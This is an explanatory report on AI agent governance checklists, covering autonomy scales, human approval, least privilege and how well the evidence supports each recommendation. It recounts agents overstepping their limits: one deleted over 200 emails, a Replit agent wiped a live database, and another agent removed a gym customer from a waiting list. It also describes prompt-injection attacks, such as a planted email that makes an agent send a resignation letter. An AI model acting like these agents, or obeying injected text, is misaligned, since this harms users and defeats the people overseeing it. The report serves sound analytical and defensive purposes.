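# AI agent governance checklists and the evidence for them

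## What agent-governance checklists are and how a recommendation can be tested

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. These tools may include a command line, a web browser, a mailbox or a payment service. With the right tools, an agent can pay a bill rather than just answer a question about it. As businesses have taken up agents, governments, security agencies, analysts and software vendors have published checklists of recommended practices for deploying them. These checklists commonly advise firms to decide how far an agent may act alone, have a person approve risky actions, limit what the agent can reach, keep logs, and make sure they can stop it.

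An agent has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes features that agents commonly share, namely some ability to plan, decide and act independently over several steps towards a user's goal. The definition above is close to the one Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) use for their experiments in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*. It excludes chatbots that only talk and older automation that follows fixed rules.

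### An agent that looks after the mail

Suppose an office manager has an agent that can read, send and delete messages and pay invoices. The manager asks it to clear this week's invoices. The agent's program sends the model that request, along with its standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model responds with an action, such as searching the inbox. The program runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and requests the next action. This repeats until the model reports that the job is done. The model's input therefore contains both the manager's commands and text written by strangers, and the model has to tell them apart.

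This makes prompt injection possible. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a website, document or email, and the agent follows them instead of its user. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) gives these examples and reports OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved. In an OpenAI demonstration retold by CyberScoop, an attacker plants an email with instructions to resign in the user's name. The user then has the agent write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent comes across the attacker's email, follows its instructions and sends the boss a letter of resignation. The more an agent can do for its user, the more an attacker gains by diverting it, as OpenAI says of its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

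Agents can do plenty of harm without an attacker. In August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and had taken another customer off a waiting list. The assistant had completed its task, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, pointed out the next day that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it. Overreach is an action like this, which goes beyond what the user asked for with no attacker involved. Agents can also make plain errors, as when the mail agent pays the right supplier the wrong amount.

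The manager could prevent most of this by checking every action, but then the agent would save very little time. IMDA concedes that people can't practically oversee all agent workflows continuously at scale. A firm's existing rules for staff are not much help either, because they rely on employees to recognise that some actions, such as resigning on someone else's behalf, would be odd. So the firm has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's agreement and which it should be unable to take, and checklists offer ready-made answers to these questions.

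### The terms the checklists share

Checklists go by many names, including framework, standard, matrix and playbook. A typical one is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. Most of its entries are safeguards, which are measures to prevent or limit harm by an agent.

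**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The six agencies' examples of getting this wrong include an email assistant with write access to any inbox. If the office manager's agent only sorts messages, it should not have a payment tool.

**Human approval**, also called human in the loop, means that a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. IMDA recommends it for certain actions, including irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. The mail agent can do all three.

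An **autonomy level** is a step on a scale of how much an agent does without human involvement. Near the bottom, the manager reviews every action the mail agent proposes. Further up, the agent works alone but stops before any payment above a set amount. At the top, it makes all payments without stopping, and someone may check the records afterwards. IMDA distinguishes autonomy from the range of actions open to the agent, which depends on its tools and permissions. This distinction is useful because an agent that can only move messages between folders can do limited damage, however autonomous it is.

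A **risk tier** is a category that a firm assigns to an agent or a use, and it determines how many safeguards apply. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and how realistic human review was. Its agent handles password resets without an engineer. It can diagnose a failed connection between two systems but needs an engineer's approval to repair it, and it does not handle security changes.

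### Adoption, function and effect

Whether anyone has adopted a safeguard, whether it works as designed, and whether it reduces harm are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The answers can differ widely, as the example of a real mailbox shows.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, let an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw work on her inbox, after telling it to confirm before acting. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent lost the instruction through compaction, when it condensed the running text it was working from, and it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that she could not stop the agent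 from her phone and had to run to the computer.

On a questionnaire the day before, Yue could truthfully have ticked the boxes for human approval and for a trial period. But the approval requirement did not work, because it was only a sentence in the agent's instructions and nothing outside the model enforced it. IMDA's later advice on OpenClaw addresses this weakness. It recommends enforcing approval through the system where possible, and attempting forbidden actions before deployment to check that the restrictions hold.

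Now suppose the software does enforce approval, so that no payment leaves the office manager's account until the manager clicks "accept". The safeguard works, but whether it reduces harm depends on how carefully the manager checks each request. After two hundred harmless requests, the manager may accept the next one without reading it. This decline in attention is called approval fatigue. IMDA warns of a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to over-trust a system that has performed well so far. The manager may also tire of the interruptions and move the work to a tool with fewer restrictions. Finding out how approval affects harm requires comparing outcomes with and without it.

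### Tested, borrowed and folklore

Recommendations can be sorted into three grades by their evidence. A recommendation is *tested* if a study compared outcomes with and without the safeguard on AI agents. It is *borrowed* if its support comes from another field, such as aviation or medicine, and nobody has made that comparison on agents. It is *folklore* if its authors present it as established but no test or evidence from another field has been found to support it.

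The grades describe the evidence for a recommendation, not whether it is good advice. A tested recommendation may have failed its test. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a written rule forbade agents to message one another, but most of those with a reason to do so posted messages anyway. Folklore may also be sound. For example, no experiment is needed to show that an agent with no means of payment cannot pay. The broader claim that firms suffer less harm overall if they withhold the payment tool would need testing, since an employee in a hurry might paste a card number into the chat.

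*AI Agent Governance*, a field guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that many proposed measures were still mainly theoretical. Experiments have since appeared, but they cover some recommendations far better than others.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Argument is the weakest kind of evidence for whether a safeguard reduces harm, and experiment is the strongest. Analogy, case reports, surveys and usage data fall in between, roughly in that order. The ranking changes with the question. For example, a good survey is better than any laboratory experiment for finding out how many firms have adopted human approval.

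We can reason about how a safeguard might work, but we need evidence to tell which of its effects is larger. For example, giving an agent more autonomy leaves people fewer chances to catch its mistakes, so it would plausibly lead to more harm. But it is equally plausible that a user whose agent asks about everything will learn to accept whatever it proposes.

An analogy adds evidence that a safeguard has worked in another setting. How strongly that evidence supports using the safeguard for agents depends on whether they resemble the original setting in the ways that matter. For instance, requiring a second signature on cheques suits a clerk who writes a few an hour. The six agencies warn that agents can outpace the people who monitor them, and at that speed the second person may approve actions without checking them.

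A case report proves that a failure can happen. For example, one deleted inbox can show that an agent can lose a written instruction. But we can't tell from a single case how often this happens, and the stated cause may be wrong. Wang and colleagues found a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

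#### The denominator problem

Collecting more cases does not fix this. Imagine a register with 10 incidents among supervised agents and 30 among unsupervised ones. It looks as if supervision cuts incidents by two thirds. The conclusion is worthless until someone knows the denominator, which is the number of agents of each kind in use. The same 40 incidents are compatible with any of the following:

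| Supervised agents in use | Unsupervised agents in use | Incident rate, supervised | Incident rate, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

Supervision looks excellent in the top row, useless in the middle one and harmful in the bottom one. Nobody outside the vendors has more than a rough idea which row applies to real agents. Public registers are also biased because people seldom report a safeguard that held, as Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Agent Incident Registry*, their catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures. In that catalogue, the share of records with real harm is highest for fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute this to autonomy, because they have no denominators or matched systems to compare, and the records for different autonomy levels reached the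 public by different routes. They cite NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation as a precedent, since NASA also says that its reports cannot show how often events occur overall.

#### Surveys and usage data

Surveys can reach firms that never report an incident. They are good for measuring adoption and what people believe about their safeguards, but poor for measuring whether those safeguards work, because the respondent may not know, as Yue's case shows.

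Usage data, such as a vendor's logs of how often people approve, refuse or interrupt an agent's actions, record behaviour directly and usually include the totals needed to calculate rates. But they lack a fair comparison between supervised and unsupervised agents. A sensible firm requires approval for payments but not for sorting newsletters. Its supervised agents may then cause more harm than its unsupervised ones because their tasks are riskier.

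#### Experiments

An experiment removes this difficulty, because the researcher decides which agents get the safeguard. The cleanest version uses a matched control, a copy of the experimental condition that lacks only the factor under test. Wang and colleagues, for example, used matched controls to test the explanation given in an incident report. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and according to the report, the cause was a database shared between development work and the live site. The researchers rebuilt the situation offline. An agent had to fix a bug in a small application, and running the application's tests, an ordinary way to check a fix, wiped the live records. The control differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models destroyed the live records in about half of the sessions with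 the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues write the quantity they estimate as

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm and H the hazard, here the shared database. The term "do" marks that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of observing where it happens to occur. If τ is above zero, the hazard causes harm for the model under test. The same subtraction works for a safeguard. Put the safeguard in the place of H, and a useful one gives a negative number.

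The choice of control matters as much when testing a recommendation as when testing for a hazard. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, and harm fell for all five models. A note of the same length that did not mention the hazard left most of the harm in place, so the improvement came from the warning's content, not from the extra text.

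An experiment's result holds for the models, tasks and simulated mailboxes in the study, and a firm's own may differ. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents may behave differently under evaluation. They also write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That seems too pessimistic for narrow questions such as the one about the shared database, but it is a fair warning against treating a laboratory result as a guarantee.

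Small samples can also mislead, particularly when nothing goes wrong. If an agent causes no harm in 15 sessions, the upper end of the 95% interval for its true harm rate is about 20%. After 30 sessions without harm, it is about 11%, or one harmful session in nine, which would be far too many for an agent that pays invoices every day.

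## What the main checklists recommend and what they cite

Seven publications from December 2025 to August 2026 fairly represent the advice firms now receive about AI agents. Governments wrote or paid for three. The others came from OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, from the analyst firm Gartner, and from two individual authors. The seven recommend mostly the same measures, but they offer little evidence that these measures reduce harm, and the sources they cite are usually other guidance.

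### Who wrote them

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the first version of the IMDA framework in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to her ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The agency says it collated current best practices with government agencies and leading companies, several of which contributed case studies. The acknowledgements include Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon Web Services. These companies know how agents behave in daily use, but they also sell agents, so they have little reason to propose advice that would keep businesses from using them.

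The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. It contains more than 100 recommended practices, grouped under designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies do not explain how they chose the practices. In a short notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) summarises the guidance as deploying agents in small steps, keeping them to low-risk tasks, strictly restricting access and having people monitor them.

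*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) covers what happens when agents deal with one another, especially across organisations. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources funded the report. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, who work at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, distilled existing research and consulted ten people about industry practice. They disclose that they used AI tools to search and summarise literature and to edit their text, and state that they verified every claim and citation.

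OWASP's list of the ten main risks of agents had the most contributors. It took over a year and involved more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology providers, according to OWASP (2025). A review board then evaluated the list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists the board's members, who include staff of the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Cisco and the security company Zenity. Vendors had a commercial interest in the result. In OWASP's announcement, for example, a company named HUMAN praises the list and then promotes its own product. The project has since grown to more than 30,000 members and added an Agent Control Standard, which OWASP (2026) announced in September.

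In May 2026, Gartner released a scale of four autonomy levels, which the trade outlet IT-Online reported with comments from the Gartner analyst Shiva Varma. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had proposed six levels in January in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026). He presents them as a sketch, says he is "genuinely uncertain" whether the idea is worth developing, and asks readers whether it might be a solution in search of a problem. The newest of the seven is a template by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. In *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, Zeltser (2026) has security managers fill in one row for each workflow in which an agent could make a costly or irreversible mistake.

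### Eleven shared recommendations

Each of the following recommendations appears in at least two of the seven publications, and most appear in four or more.

1. Assign an autonomy level or risk tier. Reavis suggests that an agent whose every action needs approval might require only a business owner's consent and an annual review. An agent that works alone while people watch for anomalies should require an executive's signature and perhaps a weekly review. Zeltser sets the level separately for each kind of action, so that an agent may read every mailbox freely but needs permission to delete a message.

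2. Require human approval for risky actions. Besides irreversible and high-stakes actions, IMDA includes unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The six agencies add that designers or operators must decide when approval is necessary, and must never leave that decision to the agent.

3. Apply least privilege. Zeltser quotes OWASP's example of "no send/delete rights for email summarizers". IMDA recommends that an agent should never have wider permissions than the person it acts for. OWASP extends the principle to "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and the security vendor Aikido both explain as granting only the minimum autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires.

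4. Isolate the agent, so that a failure cannot spread. For risky work such as running code, IMDA recommends a self-contained environment with limited access to networks and data. The six agencies would also stop agents from writing to the logs that record their actions.

5. Give the agent written rules. The six agencies recommend clear objectives with explicit "do-not-do" rules. For routine work, IMDA prefers a fixed operating procedure to letting the agent plan every step.

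6. Defend against prompt injection. The six agencies recommend checking all inputs, filtering out malicious instructions and taking into account how trustworthy each source is. IMDA suggests that agents connect only to approved tool servers. Stability Solutions, a company in one of IMDA's case studies, goes further and has employees read outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them.

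7. Log and monitor what the agent does. The six agencies want firms to monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, and to set alerts for unusual patterns. IMDA advises starting with high-risk activities such as payments, and making sure that nobody can delete the record of a failure.

8. Have an emergency stop. Gartner recommends circuit breakers, which halt the agent when it crosses a set threshold, and a quick way to reverse its actions. In a further notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also asked for ways to interrupt or halt agents.

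9. Name an owner and keep an inventory. Zeltser's template has a column for the person who answers for the agent's actions. IMDA recommends issuing all agent identities from one central system, so that a firm can find and remove agents it no longer needs. The six agencies would deny access to any agent missing from the register.

10. Test before release. IMDA recommends repeated tests of whole sequences of actions in realistic conditions, including whether the agent asks for approval when it should. The six agencies add red teaming, in which testers play the attacker.

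11. Widen autonomy gradually. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It is now extending them to other agencies and later to contractors. The six agencies also recommend taking autonomy away again after failures.

### What supports the advice

| Checklist | Central instruction | Support its authors offer |
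|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Limit what agents can do and keep people accountable | Company case studies, other guidance and a few studies |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Five invented scenarios and other frameworks |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, for OWASP | Address ten risks, granting only minimum autonomy | Named incidents for six risks, and expert review |
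| Gartner, as reported by IT-Online | Match safeguards to four autonomy levels | An analyst's opinion and a forecast |
| Reavis | Classify agents on six levels and enforce the limits technically | Analogy with cars and drones, and his own estimate |
| Reid and colleagues | Choose safeguards by how far the interacting agents share common rules | Research literature and consultation with practitioners |
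| Zeltser | Record five decisions for each workflow | A scale for cars, a survey and other guidance |

The checklists most often cite other guidance. IMDA cites an article by the consultancy PwC for least privilege and a playbook by McKinsey for isolation. Zeltser quotes OWASP and the training organisation SANS on narrow permissions. The six agencies direct readers to OWASP's lists of risks. These citations show that several groups of specialists arrived at the same advice, independently or jointly, which gives it some support. But they add evidence about harm only if someone in the chain of citations has compared agents with and without the safeguard.

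The six agencies rely on invented scenarios to explain their reasoning. In one, a firm gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done it all. The scenario is a good argument for least privilege, since an agent without the right to approve payments could not have approved these. It is much weaker support for the agencies' advice to detect anomalies, because only a trial can show whether a detector would notice such payments.

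#### Incidents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that OWASP's ten entries respond to incidents and "are not theoretical risks". They name an incident for six of the ten, including EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made an assistant leak data. They name none for the other four: abuse of identities and privileges, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures, and agents whose confident explanations mislead people into approving harmful actions. The last omission matters most here because nearly every checklist depends on human approval as a safeguard.

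An incident can also support the wrong remedy if its cause is unclear. Sotiropoulos and colleagues file Replit's deletion of a customer's database under "rogue agents", which they describe as misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The reconstruction by Wang and colleagues suggests instead that the cause was the shared database and the remedy is ordinary isolation. The original agent may have misbehaved in other ways too, but a firm that read only the category name might look for a better-behaved model and leave the shared database in place.

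The Australian gym booking incident happened three months after the six agencies published their guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate linked the incident to the guidance's warning that an agent may reach its objective by a shortcut the user never intended, and repeated the advice to have a person review and approve actions. The agencies correctly anticipated this kind of failure, but the incident does not test their advice, because nobody knows whether the user would have noticed in an approval request that another customer would be removed.

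#### Company case studies

IMDA's case studies come closer to providing data, but they report savings more often than safety results. Dayos, the automation company that sorted its IT requests into tiers, reports that its agent fully handles 60% of them and that the new system saves $121,000 a year in licences. Cyber Sierra, which builds agents for compliance work, reports that its agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the case studies gives a rate of errors or harm. Dayos could publish an error rate, because a reviewer audits a sample of its agent's automated decisions every two weeks.

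Two of the case studies describe real tests. Google and three Singapore government agencies, including IMDA, tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One agent helped people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. In another trial, instructions planted by a malicious chatbot sometimes led the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA suggests using lists of permitted websites or better prompts to prevent this, but does not report repeating the trial with either in place.

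In the other test, the consultancy Knovel checked whether an agent at the property company City Developments respected limits on who could see which data. The testers logged in as users with restricted access and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages. They then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. IMDA describes the method but not the result. The method is a good way for any firm to check whether a safeguard works as designed.

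IMDA's framework rarely cites research on AI models. In one place, it cites research by the AI developer Anthropic to warn that the written reasoning agents often produce may not faithfully explain what they did. Several checklists recommend recording this reasoning as a safeguard.

#### Surveys, estimates and forecasts

Reavis estimates that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy, decide on autonomy case by case and have no technical controls to enforce its limits. He bases this on conversations with practitioners and "various industry surveys", but does not name the surveys or give a percentage. He may well be right, but he labels this as his own estimate, so repeating it as a finding would give it more weight than he does.

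Zeltser cites the 2026 SANS AI Survey, in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy and 39% described their use as informal, with no policy. The figures support his point that many security teams have no record of what they allow. But they cover generative AI in general and do not show whether the teams with strict policies had fewer accidents.

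Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents. IT-Online's report of the prediction gives no data or method behind the figure. Even if the forecast is accurate, it isn't evidence that sorting agents into four levels prevents such incidents, because firms that used the levels might be among the 40%.

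Reavis and Zeltser both adapted their levels from the car industry's scale for automated driving. The scale's success there supports their levels only if autonomy and risk are related in a similar way for AI agents and cars.

LatticeFlow AI's commercial catalogue, *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, breaks Singapore's framework into 18 risks and 94 safeguard entries, with many safeguards appearing under several risks. It does not yet include concrete tests that a firm could pass or fail, and its entry for evaluations reads "No evaluation mapping defined yet". The catalogue also lists human approval as one remedy when agents act too quickly and too often for people to oversee them. That can make sense if the firm requires approval only for a few important actions, as the entry recommends, but adding more requests makes the problem worse.

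### Where the authors disagree

The numbered scales do not match. If the office manager's mail agent sends each message only after the manager approves it, Reavis would put it at Level 1 and Gartner at Level 3. If the agent may pay invoices of up to $1,000 alone but must ask about larger ones, it is at Level 3 for Reavis and Level 4 for Gartner. A supplier who promises "a Level 3 agent" could therefore mean one that always asks for approval or one that usually acts without it. Reid and colleagues' three tiers instead describe who governs the agents: one organisation in the first, several organisations with common rules in the second, and no central authority in the third, where agents meet on the open internet.

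The six agencies and IMDA disagree more seriously about which work agents should do at all. The agencies would restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and recommend that firms consider whether they could eliminate a repetitive task instead of automating it. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the safeguards are strong enough. Its case studies include an agent that runs a monthly payroll and another that drafts memos on the sources of private-banking clients' wealth. The payroll agent never sees salaries or account numbers, and special hardware blocks any action outside the limits that a human resources director sets for that month. The agencies' list is also less strict than their main advice. It includes human approval for system resets and the deletion of critical records, which an agent restricted to low-risk tasks would have no reason to attempt. The approval may be a backup safeguard,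 but it also suggests that the agencies expect firms to ignore the restriction.

The checklists also differ on how often a person should have to approve something. At Gartner's third level, a person approves every action. IMDA prefers a limited number of checkpoints and describes how the technology company Tencent reduces interruptions in its coding agent. The agent reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a command can last for the whole project. The user gets fewer tiring requests, but one careless approval then covers many later actions. Tencent partly addresses this with software that asks again if a command resembles an approved one but looks riskier. GovTech reduced its staff's approval requests by letting agents run some commands freely inside an isolated environment.

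The six agencies recommend having several agents approve actions of moderate importance, and adding a person when the stakes are high. But they also warn in the same guidance that a single compromised agent can exploit "trust and consensus mechanisms". Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Having a second agent check the first could still help, but how much depends on how often both make the same mistake, and the agencies give no figures for that.

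On written rules, the checklists differ mainly in emphasis. The six agencies list explicit prohibitions alongside technical restrictions. IMDA prefers a technical block to an instruction whenever the risk is high, and Reavis calls a policy meaningless if the agent still has the access that the policy forbids. IMDA makes an exception for harms that are hard to define in fixed rules, such as offensive content, which it thinks another model may judge better.

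Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the nature of security "changed forever" once AI began taking actions, whereas the six agencies regard agents as IT systems that belong within a firm's existing security programme. This disagreement about how new the problem is makes little practical difference to most of the eleven recommendations, because least privilege and logging are old security practices. It matters more for the evidence, because much of what was learned from decades of experience with other software may not apply to agents if they are something new.

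Reid and colleagues object that most of the recommendations in nearly all the other checklists assume that the firm governs the agents involved. When a firm's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent, the firm can log and stop only its own agent. Further protection depends on shared agreements and public infrastructure, and Reid and colleagues find that for some risks no existing body is in a position to act.

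### Advice that anticipates failure

Several checklist writers expect their safeguards to become less effective. Varma, the Gartner analyst, warns that approvals can deteriorate under time pressure or approval fatigue and create "a false sense of safety". The six agencies admit that an agent's logs may be so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. They recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards, including human approval. In Zeltser's template, every grant of autonomy has an expiry date, so a forgotten permission lapses. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default if its approver is unreachable.

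IMDA also gives the most specific advice on checking the approvers. In version 1.5 it added two measurements. The first is the override rate, which is how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes. IMDA writes that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. The second is response time, since very quick answers may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Few other recommendations in these checklists give a firm a number it could soon start collecting. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

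IMDA cites no study for either measurement, and both are ambiguous. If the office manager approves 199 of 200 payments, the manager may have stopped reading, or the agent may have made only one mistake. Quick answers may come from an experienced person looking at simple requests. IMDA allows for this by saying only that the numbers "may signal" a problem. A firm could tell the explanations apart by slipping in some requests that ought to be refused and counting how many the manager approves.

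## Whether autonomy levels and risk tiers measure risk

Firms that follow the checklists usually start by giving each agent an autonomy level or a risk tier, which determines how strictly many of the other recommendations apply. If these ratings are wrong, reviewers spend their time on harmless agents and give dangerous ones little attention.

A scale used this way should pass three tests. It passes the agreement test if two people who assess the same agent separately give it the same level. It passes the prediction test if, under the same safeguards, agents at higher levels do more harm than agents at lower levels. It passes the benefit test if firms that assign safeguards by level suffer less harm than similar firms that put the same effort into another approach, such as giving every agent the same safeguards.

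The agreement test is by far the easiest to run, since it needs only two reviewers and a list of agents. It also matters for the other two tests, because a level that varies with the assessor can't be closely linked to harm. None of the designers of the agent schemes described below report running any of the three tests. The Agent Incident Registry's harm shares by autonomy level can't replace the prediction test, because they lack denominators.

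### From underwater vehicles to cars

Engineers had scales like these long before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could share control of an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale described a designer's options and did not rate their danger. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does the whole job alone. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it.

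*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. The office manager's mail agent, for instance, reads and analyses every invoice unaided but needs approval for large payments, and a single level for the whole agent would hide that difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. Someone who used to make payments, for example, may now have the different job of approving the agent's.

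The best-known descendant is the car industry's scale, SAE J3016, which runs from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must watch the road all the time. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver takes over on request. At level 4, the car doesn't need the driver to take over within those conditions. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, cite the scale as proof that levels can anchor regulation and industry practice. The scale gave carmakers and regulators a common vocabulary, but its levels describe how driving is divided between the car and the driver, not how often the car crashes. A level 4 shuttle at walking pace on a closed campus may well be safer than a level 2 car on a motorway.

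### Objections to the older scales

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reports a review of many studies on levels of autonomy that the US Department of Defense had funded. The board's task force found the levels "not particularly helpful" for design and even "counter-productive". It thought they draw attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought they wrongly imply that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, when the computer and operator may divide the work differently for each function. A single level would not fit the mail agent either, since it can sort newsletters by itself while it waits for someone to approve a payment.

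*The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) took up the board's criticism and added that the levels do not always form an order. It distinguishes two meanings of autonomy, self-sufficiency (what a machine can manage alone) and self-directedness (its freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because a large team of engineers managed them closely for fear of an expensive failure. The danger lies in the opposite mismatch, when a machine has more freedom than its abilities justify. A thermostat can safely run unsupervised because its task is so narrow.

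Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale assumes more automation must mean less human control. He proposes separate axes for automation and control, and recommends aiming high on both. Suppose the mail agent pays routine invoices automatically, but the manager sets the limits, sees every payment and has an hour to cancel it. This arrangement would rank as low in human control on a single scale, but high in both automation and control on Shneiderman's axes.

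These arguments rest on experience and logic, not on tests of whether levels predict harm. The Defense Science Board was also concerned with designing vehicles, and it wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy. A scale that is useless to a designer could still help a security manager decide which agents to review first. But the manager would need levels that can be put in order, and would have to decide what to do with an agent that works at several levels at once.

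### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the levels by what the user does. It treats autonomy as how far the developer designs an agent to act without the user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice, and a very capable agent can have little of it. To show this, the paper uses the example of a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release. The model, tools and request stay the same, and only the user's role changes.

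| Level and user's role | How the work proceeds | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. | Planning by the user, and no action without a request or approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Both work on the plan and divide the tasks. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over. | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress |
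| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but not take over. | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone until it needs a password or a confirmation. | Approval for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can only read the activity log or shut the agent down. | An emergency off-switch |

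When writing up its findings, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent chooses a format and asks the user to confirm it. The level 4 user has less to think about than the level 3 user and can more easily stop paying attention. Feng and colleagues list this inattention as an open problem at level 4, along with how an agent can tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

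The levels describe user involvement well, but they do not measure risk, because they leave out what the agent's tools let it do. Feng and colleagues also observe that an agent that can earn money on its own is about as risky as one that first needs a simple click of approval. If so, the prediction test could fail between levels 4 and 5, where many firms would most want a clear difference. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so a level 4 rating does not guarantee that a human approves anything.

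Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, should issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. The outside body would then run its own private tests. The developer would need to renew the certificate if it later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that edits databases.

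Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation", which they sketch but have not run. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If its success rate reaches a threshold, it is at level 5. If not, a user offers approvals in the next round, advice in the one after that, and so on until the agent succeeds. This is a weak basis for certification, because an agent that acts without involving anyone would still miss the level 5 rating if it failed too many tasks in the first round. A certifier would need to check separately whether the agent waits for approval before it acts.

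### Separating ability from permission

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed two scales in place of one. *Separating Capability from Permission* grades what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. This is close to the distinction that Bradshaw and colleagues drew thirteen years earlier, but the paper adds a decision procedure. Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which sets a ceiling on its permission. They then use the company's existing risk questionnaires to find a permission level with acceptable risk. If even A1 is too risky, the developers must redesign the application.

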